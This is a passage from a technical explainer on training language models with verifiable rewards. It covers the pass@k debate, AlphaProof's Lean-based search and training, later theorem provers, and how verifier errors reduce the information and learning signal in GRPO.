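| Benchmark | Base model, 1 attempt | After GRPO, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | After GRPO, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 96.2% | 93.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 10.8% | 53.3% | 46.7% |

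This conclusion is disputed, however. If one of eight training attempts at a problem passes, the estimated pass rate is 1/8, and at that rate the chance of at least one pass in 256 attempts (pass@256) is almost 1. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and so lower pass@256 on other problems. Overall pass@256 could therefore fall even while the model learns to solve some problems for the first time.

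To check, Chen and colleagues followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, mostly early on, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. They also trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, penalizing those failures. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks they tested. If the pass rate is 1%, eight failures carry only 0.12 bits, yet penalizing them steered the model away from its usual mistakes and made other approaches more likely.

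A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. It raised pass@256 on the other three benchmarks by at most 0.4 points. These results are stronger evidence that the usual decline can be avoided than that training enabled the model to solve many new problems.

Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. If training raises that rate to 1 in 100, the model has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. It then appears to have gained an ability, although it has only become ten times more likely to do something it could already do.

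Studies of what happens inside the models disagree too. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B from one training run. They inserted arithmetic mistakes into the model's solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the mistakes from its internal activity. The classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout the run, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training clearly changed the model's activity at the final answer but hardly changed it during the reasoning.

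Bangera and Gupta read this as sharpening, but their evidence has gaps. The first version of the model they examined had already been trained for 200 steps, so they couldn't see any changes before that. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points over the run, which leaves little change to explain. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which they take as proof that the model had the knowledge from the start. They measured this on 128 problems, so the rise is about three more problems solved.

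*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite conclusion. It describes 13 internal features (recurring patterns of activity) that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and interprets them as behaviors that training built from scratch. Both findings can be true, because a network might acquire new patterns while still detecting arithmetic mistakes the way it always did. Some of the 13 features may also have been present from the start but too weak to measure.

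Longer training and better-ordered problems may extend what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points to studies in which long, carefully controlled runs did so. The survey of reasoning models attributes many of the conflicting results to how well the base model already suits the task. The OLMo-2 experiments fit that explanation, since training on the same verdicts barely improved an early version of the model but greatly improved a later one.

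In principle, training can't produce an attempt to which the base model gives zero probability, but this rules out almost nothing, because language models normally give every sequence of tokens some probability, however tiny. In practice, the limit is how long the developer can wait for a rare success. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, making it succeed every time takes a change of only about 20 bits, but the first pass takes a million attempts on average. Training on easier problems first can shorten that wait by raising the pass rate.

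## AlphaProof and what a proof checker supplies

A proof assistant can also shorten the wait for a first success, because it gives feedback on each step of a proof as well as on the finished attempt. AlphaProof, a theorem prover that Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024, depends on that feedback. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in full. AlphaProof learned mostly by trying to prove or disprove about 80 million Lean statements. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, it solved three of the six problems.

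### A proof as a series of moves

During a proof, Lean displays the tactic state, a text that lists the available facts (hypotheses) and the remaining goals. AlphaProof treats this state as the position in a one-player game. Each move is a single tactic, also written as text, and Lean returns either a new state or an error.

Take the statement that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. One proof has four tactics:

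| Tactic | What it does | Lean's response |
|---|---|---|
| intro h | Assumes that P and Q are true, and names this fact h | One goal: Q and P |
| constructor | Splits the goal in two | Two goals: Q, and P |
| exact h.2 | Uses the second half of h | Goal Q is finished |
| exact h.1 | Uses the first half of h | Goal P is finished, and so is the proof |

If the second tactic were "exact h", Lean would return an error, because h proves "P and Q" and the goal is "Q and P".

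An episode starts with a statement and ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or the computing budget runs out. The reward is −1 for every tactic, so shorter proofs have higher totals. When a tactic splits a goal into independent subgoals, every one of them needs a proof, but the total counts only the subgoal with the longest:

$$G(s) = -1 + \min_i G(s_i)$$

Here G(s) is the total reward from state s onward, and the sᵢ are the subgoals the tactic leaves. If it leaves none, the second term is zero. In the example, each of the last two tactics finishes its subgoal, so each subgoal has a total of −1. The splitting tactic brings this to −2 and the first tactic to −3. The whole proof has four tactics, but the total is the negative of the length of its longest branch.

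Hubert and colleagues score a tactic by its hardest subgoal because this encourages even splits. A tactic that leaves two subgoals of five tactics each gets −6, while one that leaves subgoals of one and nine tactics gets −10, though both proofs have 11 tactics. Adding up the subgoals would be the more obvious rule, since it would favor the proof with the fewest tactics overall, but it would score these two proofs equally.

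### The network and the search

A transformer with 3 billion weights takes the tactic state as input and produces six candidate tactics, along with an estimate of the total reward still to come. This is in effect an estimate of how many tactics the longest branch still needs. DeepMind first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, passing through them roughly 50 times, and then on 300,000 pairs, each a state and the tactic a person used there. The pairs came from Mathlib, Lean's library of human-written mathematics.

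The network guides a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, the game-playing program. The search builds up a tree of states connected by tactics, one simulation at a time:

1. Starting from the original statement, the program follows the most promising tactic at each state until it reaches a state it has not yet explored.
2. The network proposes six tactics there, and Lean runs them. The program discards any that cause errors and merges any that lead to the same state.
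3. The network estimates how hard the state is, and the program uses this estimate to update its scores for the tactics along the path.

A tactic's score combines its value with a bonus for tactics that the search has rarely tried. If T is the estimated number of tactics left, the value is 0.99 to the power T − 1, which is 1 for a proof that needs one more tactic and about 0.83 for one that needs 20 more.

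The bonus also depends slightly on the probability the network gave the tactic. With the settings in the supplementary tables of Hubert and colleagues, a tactic with a probability of 50% gets a weight of 0.997, and one with a probability of 1% gets 0.977. The network's probabilities therefore matter mainly in deciding which tactics enter the tree. The search adds more candidates to states it visits often, but it adds a second batch of six only after about 2,150 visits.

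When a goal has split into subgoals, the program reverses its usual preference and works on the unproved subgoal that looks hardest, because any effort on the easier ones is wasted if that one has no proof.

AlphaProof keeps one tree for the whole attempt and can return to any earlier state. It has no opponent, so it doesn't have to commit to a move and wait for a reply, as a chess program does. When AlphaProof finds a proof, the ordinary Lean program checks the complete file again and confirms that the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

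### Thousands of responses and one verdict

AlphaProof gives a new problem a budget of 250 simulations and can give a difficult one up to 16,000. At six tactics per simulation, Lean may run about 1,500 tactics in the smaller search and 96,000 in the larger. But the whole attempt either succeeds or times out, so its outcome provides at most one bit of information.

Lean's responses to individual tactics make a successful proof more likely. Suppose a proof needs ten tactics, and at each step the network chooses with equal probability among ten candidates, only one of which works. If Lean checks only the finished proof, the network succeeds on average once in 10 billion attempts. If Lean immediately rejects five of the wrong candidates at each step, the chance rises to about one in 10 million. The errors provide one bit per step, which over ten steps makes success 1,024 times more likely.

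Splitting goals can help just as much. Suppose a theorem reduces to two subgoals, and the network has a 1% chance of proving each one in a single attempt. A model that writes complete proofs has to prove both in the same attempt, which takes 10,000 attempts on average. A search that keeps each subgoal once Lean has accepted its proof needs about 100 attempts for each, or 200 in all.

In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) use the term "execution-guided" for provers that are given Lean's state after each tactic. An "execution-agnostic" prover writes the whole proof before Lean checks it, so it also has to predict what each tactic does. NanoProof is a small open version of AlphaProof's design, trained with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation AlphaProof used. It solved 50.8% of the competition problems in miniF2F's test set, with 16 attempts at each.

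Lean's response to a tactic shows whether the step is legal and what remains to be proved, but not whether the remaining goal is any easier. In a typical NanoProof run, 18% of the tactics that Lean accepted led back to a goal already on the path, so the program had to filter these out itself.

Like the final verdict, these responses follow from Lean's public rules, so they add usable information but no Shannon information.

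### What the network trains on

What AlphaProof stores depends on how the attempt ends:

- **Proof:** It stores each state in the proof with the tactic that worked there and the number of tactics left in the longest branch.
- **Disproof:** It stores the same data, taken from a proof that the statement's negation is true.
- **Timeout:** It stores nothing for the network. Only the program that selects problems records the failure.

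The network then trains to predict the tactic from the state, as it did with human proofs. This is expert iteration with a tree search as the expert. The reward of −1 per tactic provides the target for the network's estimate of the remaining proof length. This estimate steers the search toward short proofs, which the network learns to imitate. The reward does not train the tactic predictions through a policy gradient.

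Because AlphaProof discards its failed attempts, every state in the training data has a proof. The network therefore estimates how long a proof will be if one exists. The 2022 Lean prover, by contrast, kept goals that its searches had reached but not proved, and used them as negative examples.

Training used about a million updates of 4,096 state–tactic pairs each, or 4.1 billion pairs counting repeats. A tenth were human-written pairs from Mathlib, which supplied only 300,000, so each appeared about 1,400 times. The rest came from a store that held up to 60 million pairs from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs.

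When the checker accepts a proof of 20 tactics, that one verdict yields 20 training pairs. In expert iteration without a search, how much the model changed depended only on the pass rate, not on the number of tokens in a kept attempt. With a search, the pass rate no longer determines how much the model changes, because the search finds proofs that the network would almost never write in a single attempt.

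In the ten-step example, the network alone has a one in 10 billion chance of writing the proof, so training it to write that proof every time would be a change of 33 bits. But if half of all searches on such problems succeed, a verdict of success carries only one bit. The other 32 bits come from computation, since the search tried many tactics and Lean computed the result of each one.

AlphaProof's results fit this account. By the end of training, it solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not match that even with far larger searches, so the network had learned some of what it would otherwise have had to find by search.

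A model that imitates a successful proof also imitates any tactics the proof didn't need. Kripner and Straka tested for these by removing a tactic and checking in Lean whether the rest still worked. This shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. Such steps can't be identified from a final verdict on the original proof, but a proof assistant makes it easy to check an edited version.

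### Turning a million problems into 80 million statements

A theorem prover needs new statements to train on, whereas a chess program can start every game from the same position. People have written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language, so DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini 1.5 Pro language model to translate problems into Lean, a task known as auto-formalisation.

Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini used these examples to generate reasoning for the other translations, which produced about 7,000 training examples. The translator then practised on problems that already had an expert translation. A low-budget version of AlphaProof tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the expert's, and those it proved equivalent joined the training data, raising the number of examples to about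 70,000. The expert translation served as an answer key, and Lean made it possible to accept correct translations that were written differently.

The translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. It wrote several versions of each problem, and the team reran improved versions of the translator on the same problems. For problems that ask for an answer, such as "find all n", the team collected plausible answers and had the translator build them into the statements. Translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), compared with about 80,000 for the main training run.

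Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 IMO problems shortly before the 2024 contest, a single translation was correct 60% of the time. The rate was 81.3% for algebra but only 33.3% for combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. On 50 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, the overall rate was 64%.

Suppose the original problem is to show that n² is at least 2n for every whole number n from 2 upward. If the translator leaves out "from 2 upward", the Lean statement is false, and AlphaProof can disprove it with n = 1, because 1² is less than 2 × 1. If the translator instead requires n to be both less than 2 and greater than 2, no such number exists, so the statement is true whatever it claims about n. A prover can complete the proof in a line or two by pointing out the contradiction.

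In both cases Lean's verdict is correct for the statement as written, so the stored pairs are valid examples of which tactic to use in which state, and the prover can learn from them. It might learn to look for small counterexamples from the first case and for contradictory assumptions from the second. But neither result solves the original problem, because Lean checked a mistranslation of it.

Bad translations can still waste effort, either because the translated statement is trivial or because it is false and AlphaProof keeps trying to prove it. Problem selection has to account for both cases.

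### Choosing problems by trying to disprove them

A program called the matchmaker chooses each problem and decides at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it, with equal chances. It gives each statement a weight based on its record:

| Record so far | Weight |
|---|---|
| New, tried fewer than 8 times, or solved in some recent attempts but not all | 1 |
| Still unsolved after at least 8 attempts | 0.1 |
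| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

The matchmaker is therefore ten times as likely to pick a given statement with mixed results as a given unsolved one, and a thousand times as likely to pick it as one that AlphaProof has mastered. Like the methods that look for pass rates near one half, this favors statements whose verdicts are hard to predict, but it needs only a short record of each statement's results.

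AlphaProof tries to disprove statements half the time. If a statement is true, every attempt to disprove it must fail, so the network learns nothing from those attempts. But if a statement is false, a single disproof removes it from the unsolved list for good. Without disproofs, it would stay on the list forever, because every attempt to prove it would fail. It would also get larger searches, since the matchmaker multiplies the budget by 1.17 for each recent failure. After 27 failures, the budget would rise from 250 simulations to the limit of 16,000.

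This was probably a good trade, given how many of the translations were bad. The share of statements that AlphaProof had proved or disproved rose steadily during training, until only a fraction remained undecided. NanoProof's matchmaker also gives less weight to theorems with a known one-tactic proof, since no shorter proof is possible.

### Rewarding individual tactics

AlphaProof uses Lean's step-by-step responses during the search, but a failed attempt contributes nothing to the network's training. Most provers trained by reinforcement learning also use a single pass/fail reward for the completed proof, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). Lean can also report where a failed proof first went wrong, which in a proof of 20 tactics could provide up to 4.3 bits beyond the pass/fail result.

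Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, tried to use this information. They started with two provers of 7 billion weights that write whole proofs, one of them the model from STP. Each prover trained on 10,000 statements with four attempts at each. Every attempt received the usual GRPO advantage, plus a separate reward for each tactic:

- If the proof passed, every tactic earned 1.
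- If it failed, tactics before the first error earned −0.05.
- The tactic with the first error, and all those after it, earned −0.1.

The rule treats everything after the first error as wrong because the model wrote those tactics based on a state that did not exist. Kim and Yun subtracted the group's pass rate from each reward and applied the result only to the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic. Spreading the reward over all the tactic's tokens worked less well.

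The STP model's results are the percentages of problems solved within 32 or 64 attempts. ProofNet is a set of undergraduate mathematics problems.

| Training on top of STP | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Verdicts only | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Verdicts and tactic rewards | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
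| Verdicts and tactic rewards, with −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |

Adding tactic rewards gave one model up to 1.4 points more than training on verdicts alone, and the other 0.4 to 1.0 points more. These gains are small, since 1.3 points on miniF2F is about three problems, and many scores varied by half a point or more between measurements.

In the version in the last row of the table, every tactic in a failed proof gets the same penalty, so the reward doesn't show where the error is. That version still did better than verdicts alone on miniF2F, which raises doubts about where the gains came from. Information about the error's position seemed to help only on ProofNet, by about one point.

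The size of the rewards may explain this. If two of the four attempts pass, each tactic in a passing proof gets +0.5 after the subtraction. In a failing proof, a tactic before the error gets −0.55 and a later one gets −0.6. The tactic reward therefore mostly repeats the verdict, applied to the tokens that choose the tactic, and the location of the error changes it by only 0.05.

When all four attempts fail, GRPO alone would give no signal, but this method still gives one. Tactics before the first error get −0.05 and later ones get −0.1, so the update discourages the later ones more. It also makes the earlier, valid tactics less likely, even though some of them may belong to a correct proof.

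Kim and Yun also trained on tactic rewards without the usual verdict reward. The STP model trained this way solved 56.8% of miniF2F within 64 attempts, compared with 59.2% when trained on both rewards. They attribute the difference to the lack of an overall goal. The experiment is modest evidence that richer feedback from Lean helps, and weaker evidence that it helps because of the extra bits about errors.

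### More computation for one problem

AlphaProof can spend more computation on a problem by running a longer search or by training further on that problem before trying again. Hubert and colleagues measured both on a corrected version of miniF2F, on 258 past IMO problems outside geometry, and on 189 Putnam problems that they had kept out of training.

| Average computation per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO | Putnam |
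|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Further training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Further training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof solved about 11 percentage points more of the IMO and Putnam problems when it searched 360 times longer. Further training, with 1,000 times the computation of that longer search, added another 15 to 17 points. These computation figures exclude the main training run.

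The further training, called test-time reinforcement learning, addresses the lack of information in repeated failures. If AlphaProof never proves the target statement, it has no successful proof of it to imitate. A Gemini model therefore writes variants of the target, guided by 791 examples of problems and their variants. Some of the new variants simplify the statement, for example by restricting a claim about all whole numbers to even numbers. Others generalize it or propose a lemma or a step of a possible proof. A separate program produces variants by systematically changing the assumptions and goals.

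The most promising variants become the starting point for more, over up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands of variants for each target. A copy of AlphaProof then goes through the same training loop as before, with these variants in place of the general collection. It may solve some variants early, and training on their proofs can help it solve harder ones.

The gains varied by subject. Between the smallest and largest budgets, the share of IMO problems solved rose from 38.6% to 75.7% in number theory, but only from 11.2% to 20.3% in combinatorics. The translator also did worst on combinatorics, so the training set may have contained fewer faithful translations of combinatorics problems.

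For the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 candidates for each. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

AlphaProof proved all three after two to three days of further training per problem, while human contestants have nine hours over two days for all six problems. Only five contestants solved Problem 6, one of the three. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

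### Provers since AlphaProof

In 2025, the strongest published provers, such as Goedel-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover, were built from large language models that reason at length and write proofs as text, instead of the earlier small networks with large tree searches. Kripner and Straka point out that this approach benefits easily from general progress in language models, whereas AlphaProof's design needs specially prepared proof data and close integration with Lean. They consider it an open question which approach would do better with equal computation.

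Later systems went back to using Lean during a proof attempt. Seed-Prover 1.5 learned to call tools during training and solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, combined tree search with reasoning in ordinary language and reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 IMO.

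By 2026, a general language model with access to Lean could do as well or better without further training for theorem proving. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) built a simple loop around such a model. The model edits a Lean file and reads the errors and remaining goals after each edit. When it submits the file, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement. If the proof fails, the model summarizes what it has learned and continues from the current file. One successful attempt went through 1,123 such summaries.

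This changes how the model uses Lean's feedback. AlphaProof's search uses an error only to discard a tactic, and GRPO reduces a whole attempt to one number. A model in the h1 loop reads the full error text, which may include both the required fact and the one the model supplied. Any lesson stays in the model's notes and the Lean file for that problem, and the weights don't change.

AlphaProof proved 50 of a sample of 100 research conjectures with known solutions. The h1 loop with DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, matched this for less than $0.30 per problem. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the loop proved 78 and also solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO.

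Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Eureka*, report similar results for a public proving service that uses a newer version of the DeepSeek model. It proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems, for an average of $0.17 each. The first attempt succeeded on 85.7%, and the other proofs came from restarting with the partial work saved. The paper's table of published results lists 12.8% for Goedel-Prover-V2 and 86.5% for Seed-Prover 1.5, both from 2025. A system called HOA, which uses GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 100%.

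Some of these models may have seen solutions to old Putnam problems in pre-training, so the 2026 IMO is a better test. Eureka solved five of its six problems. These results are evidence that a prover no longer needs its own large training run like AlphaProof's. They don't show that training on verdicts has become unnecessary, because the companies behind the general models had already trained them extensively, and that training may have included mathematics with verifiers, or even Lean.

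AI systems have produced Lean-checked proofs in research as well as in competitions. In January 2026, Aristotle started from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro and produced a Lean proof that resolved Problem 728 on a list of Paul Erdős's questions. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously, with no earlier solution found in the literature. Ganguly and colleagues note that AlphaProof Nexus, a later DeepMind system, resolved nine more open Erdős problems. The h1 loop settled eight of the 236 open statements that Moalla and colleagues gave it, including variants of two Erdős problems.

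As provers improve, mistakes in the statements become easier to find and more important to fix. Moalla and colleagues found several in a public collection of conjectures when h1 produced surprisingly short disproofs. One was of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman had proved two decades earlier. The disproof was valid only for the Lean version of the conjecture, which was missing a hypothesis.

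## How verifier errors reduce the information in a verdict

Lean's verdict on the faulty Poincaré statement was correct but irrelevant to the conjecture. Answer checkers and unit tests can err more directly, by passing a wrong attempt (a false positive) or failing a correct one (a false negative). Both kinds of error reduce the information a verdict gives about whether an attempt is correct.

### The verifier as a noisy channel

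In information theory, a noisy channel is a link that sometimes alters the message it carries. Here the message is whether an attempt is correct, and the verdict is what arrives. Let f be the false positive rate, the probability that a wrong attempt passes, and m the false negative rate, the probability that a correct attempt fails. With errors, the share of attempts that pass no longer equals the share that are correct. So let p now stand for the probability that an attempt is correct, and q for the probability that it passes:

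$$q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

The information that the verdict carries about correctness is its entropy minus the uncertainty that the verifier's own mistakes add:

$$I = H(q) - p\,H(m) - (1-p)\,H(f)$$

A perfect verifier makes the last two terms zero and q equal to p, which gives the familiar H(p).

Suppose a verifier passes every correct attempt and 20% of wrong ones, and the model is right half the time. Then 60% of attempts pass, so the verdict has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Some of that entropy is noise, because the verdict on a wrong attempt is random, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. Half the attempts are wrong, so subtracting half of 0.72 leaves 0.61 bits of information about whether an attempt is correct, compared with 1 bit from a perfect verifier.

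On a hard problem, a much lower error rate removes a larger share of the information in a verdict. If the model is right 1% of the time and 5% of wrong attempts pass, then out of 10,000 attempts, 100 correct ones and 495 wrong ones pass. Only 17% of the passes are correct, and each verdict carries 0.042 bits on average, compared with 0.081 if the verifier made no errors.

| Share of attempts that are correct | Bits, no errors | Bits, 5% false positives | Bits, 5% false negatives | Share of passes that are correct, 5% false positives |
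|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.424 | 0.339 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.339 | 0.424 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 17% |
| 0.001 | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0106 | 2% |

False positives do the most harm on hard problems, because only wrong attempts can produce them and nearly all attempts are wrong. False negatives do more harm on easy problems, where most attempts are correct. Most passes are correct only if the false positive rate is below roughly the model's success rate, p. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a verifier that passes one wrong attempt in a hundred will pass about ten wrong attempts for every correct attempt the model makes.

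A lemma in Aksu's *Odds Law* simplifies this calculation. A pass multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by (1 − m)/f. In the example this factor is 20, so odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99. The factor also limits how much information a pass carries when successes are rare. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a pass from a perfect verifier carries 9.97 bits. With 5% false positives, a pass makes the attempt at most 20 times as likely to be correct, so it carries at most about 4.3 bits.

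If a verifier never fails a correct attempt, a failure proves that the attempt was wrong, and only the passes are in doubt. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes several verifiers that come close to this. Constraint checks on logic puzzles caught only 35–56% of wrong solutions, and a language model that checked its own answers to olympiad problems caught 9–13%. The paper proposes trusting the failures and treating the passes as unlabeled. Expert iteration instead discards the failures and imitates the passes, so in the 1% example, 83% of its training examples would be wrong.

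### Youden's index and the group average

Youden's index, J, is the rate at which correct attempts pass minus the rate at which wrong attempts pass:

$$J = (1-m) - f$$

It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts are random. It is negative if wrong attempts pass more often than correct ones.

Let c be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward r is f for wrong attempts and 1 − m for correct ones. Since 1 − m equals f + J, one formula covers both cases:

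$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = f + Jc$$

The expected reward is therefore the true reward c, scaled by J, plus the constant f. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which for a large group is close to f + Jp. What remains is

$$(f + Jc) - (f + Jp) = J(c - p)$$

The constant cancels because it adds the same amount to the expected reward of every attempt, right or wrong, and therefore to the group average. A perfect verifier would give c − p, so random errors shrink the expected update by the factor J without changing its direction.

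*Checking the Checkers* notes that GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which adds a further factor. On hard problems this factor matters more than J. With 1% of attempts correct and 5% false positives, J is 0.95, and the false positives raise the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.24. The advantage of a correct attempt over a wrong one falls to 40% of what a perfect verifier would give, whereas J alone would reduce it only to 95%. With 5% false negatives instead of false positives, J is the same, but 97% of the advantage remains.

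### The threshold at J = 0

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where this leads over a whole training run. They sort attempts at a problem into correct and wrong, and let GRPO take many tiny steps. In its simplest form, their equation for the share of correct attempts is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. If the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, everything on the right except J is positive, so J alone decides the direction. If J is above zero, p climbs toward 1, and errors affect only how long that takes. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move. If J is below zero, training makes the model worse until it is always wrong.

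The amount of information in the verdicts doesn't explain the threshold. A verifier that fails every correct attempt and passes every wrong one has a J of −1, but its verdicts carry as many bits as a perfect verifier's. As Aksu points out, anyone who knew the verdicts were reversed could swap them. GRPO reinforces attempts that pass, so it uses the same information to train the model toward wrong answers.

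Expert iteration follows a similar pattern in the ideal case, where the model learns to reproduce its passing attempts in their original proportions. With 5% false positives, each round multiplies the odds of a correct attempt by 20. A model that starts at 1% correct reaches 17% after one round, 80% after two, and 99% after three. This assumes that each wrong attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing in every round, which is false if the verifier always passes the same wrong program.

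Rad and colleagues add one exception. If training penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, p settles at a value below 1 that depends on J, so random errors lower the final accuracy as well as the speed of training.

### Testing the threshold

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems with eight attempts per group. They used unit tests to get the true verdicts, then flipped some at random, independently for each attempt. They ran each setting five times, going through the problems twice in each run.

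| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The signs match the prediction. The two runs with J at 0.3 also fit the equation once the standard deviation is included. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the equation predicts that learning begins at 52% of normal speed with false negatives and 23% with false positives. The actual gains were 40% and 23% of the gain without errors. The comparison is rough because the problems varied in difficulty.

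At an accuracy near 13%, false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues explain the difference by how quickly the last errors disappear, but under that part of their theory, false negatives should do more harm late in training, when most attempts are correct. Without false negatives, the share of wrong attempts eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², while with them it falls only as 1/t.

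The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the slow decline the equation implies for a J so close to zero. According to the paper, this may be because a failing model writes longer attempts, which hit the length limit and fail automatically. The claim that errors change only the speed is also untested, because the runs stopped while the noisy ones were still behind.

### How much random error a model tolerates

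Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report much smaller losses in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 simple Python problems, with 16 attempts per group and three unit tests per problem. The reward was the fraction of tests that an attempt passed, with a penalty of 0.25 for attempts without a code block. In the main experiment, they inverted either all the test results in a group or none, at random. Without errors, the model's average test score rose from 48.7% to a best of 90.0%.

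| Share of groups inverted | J | Change in best score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.1 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.3 |
| 50% | 0.0 | −30.1 |

The validation set had only 90 problems, and the true loss at 20% could plausibly be as large as 2 points.

Inverting every verdict in a group is an unusually mild kind of error. If this is the only error that can occur, the ranking of attempts is either exactly right or exactly backward, and knowing whether the group was inverted is enough to correct it. At a success rate of one half, 16 error-free pass/fail verdicts carry 16 bits. With a 10% chance that the whole group is inverted, they still carry at least 15.5 bits. If each verdict instead has its own 10% chance of flipping, they carry only 8.5 bits. Plesner and colleagues also tested independent flips, and a 10% flip rate lowered the best score by 3.6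 points, although that figure comes from only two runs.

Repetition also helped. The model saw each problem about 33 times, with new errors each time, so at a 20% error rate about 27 of those times pushed it in the right direction. Rad and colleagues' model saw each problem only twice.

Both studies found that verifier errors reduce the gain from training, but they differ on how much, and most of the difference probably comes from their designs. With a J of 0.7, Rad and colleagues' model kept 73% of the normal gain after two passes through the data. With independent flips and a J of 0.8, Plesner and colleagues' model kept 91% after many more passes. These results are consistent with errors mainly slowing learning, but the models and problems differ too much for the comparison to test that explanation.

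The model gained 11 points even at a 50% error rate, where J was zero. The inversions didn't affect the penalty for missing code blocks, so the reward still taught the model to format its answers. Some of the gains at lower error rates may also come from better formatting.

Plesner and colleagues also varied false positives and false negatives separately, but their design couldn't compare the two, because swapping the error rates produced exactly the same mix of updates for groups in which every attempt contained code. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) provides better evidence from training a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics. With GRPO, 10% false negatives reduced average accuracy from 48.4% to 47.8%, and 10% false positives reduced it from 48.4% to 46.8%.

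*Checking the Checkers* collects results that J alone doesn't predict. When Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Zhu and Kang, who concluded that noisy data is destructive, used a different kind of error. They replaced stored answers with the model's own wrong answers, so the same mistake earned a reward every time. The model's score fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

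### Correct answers that checkers reject

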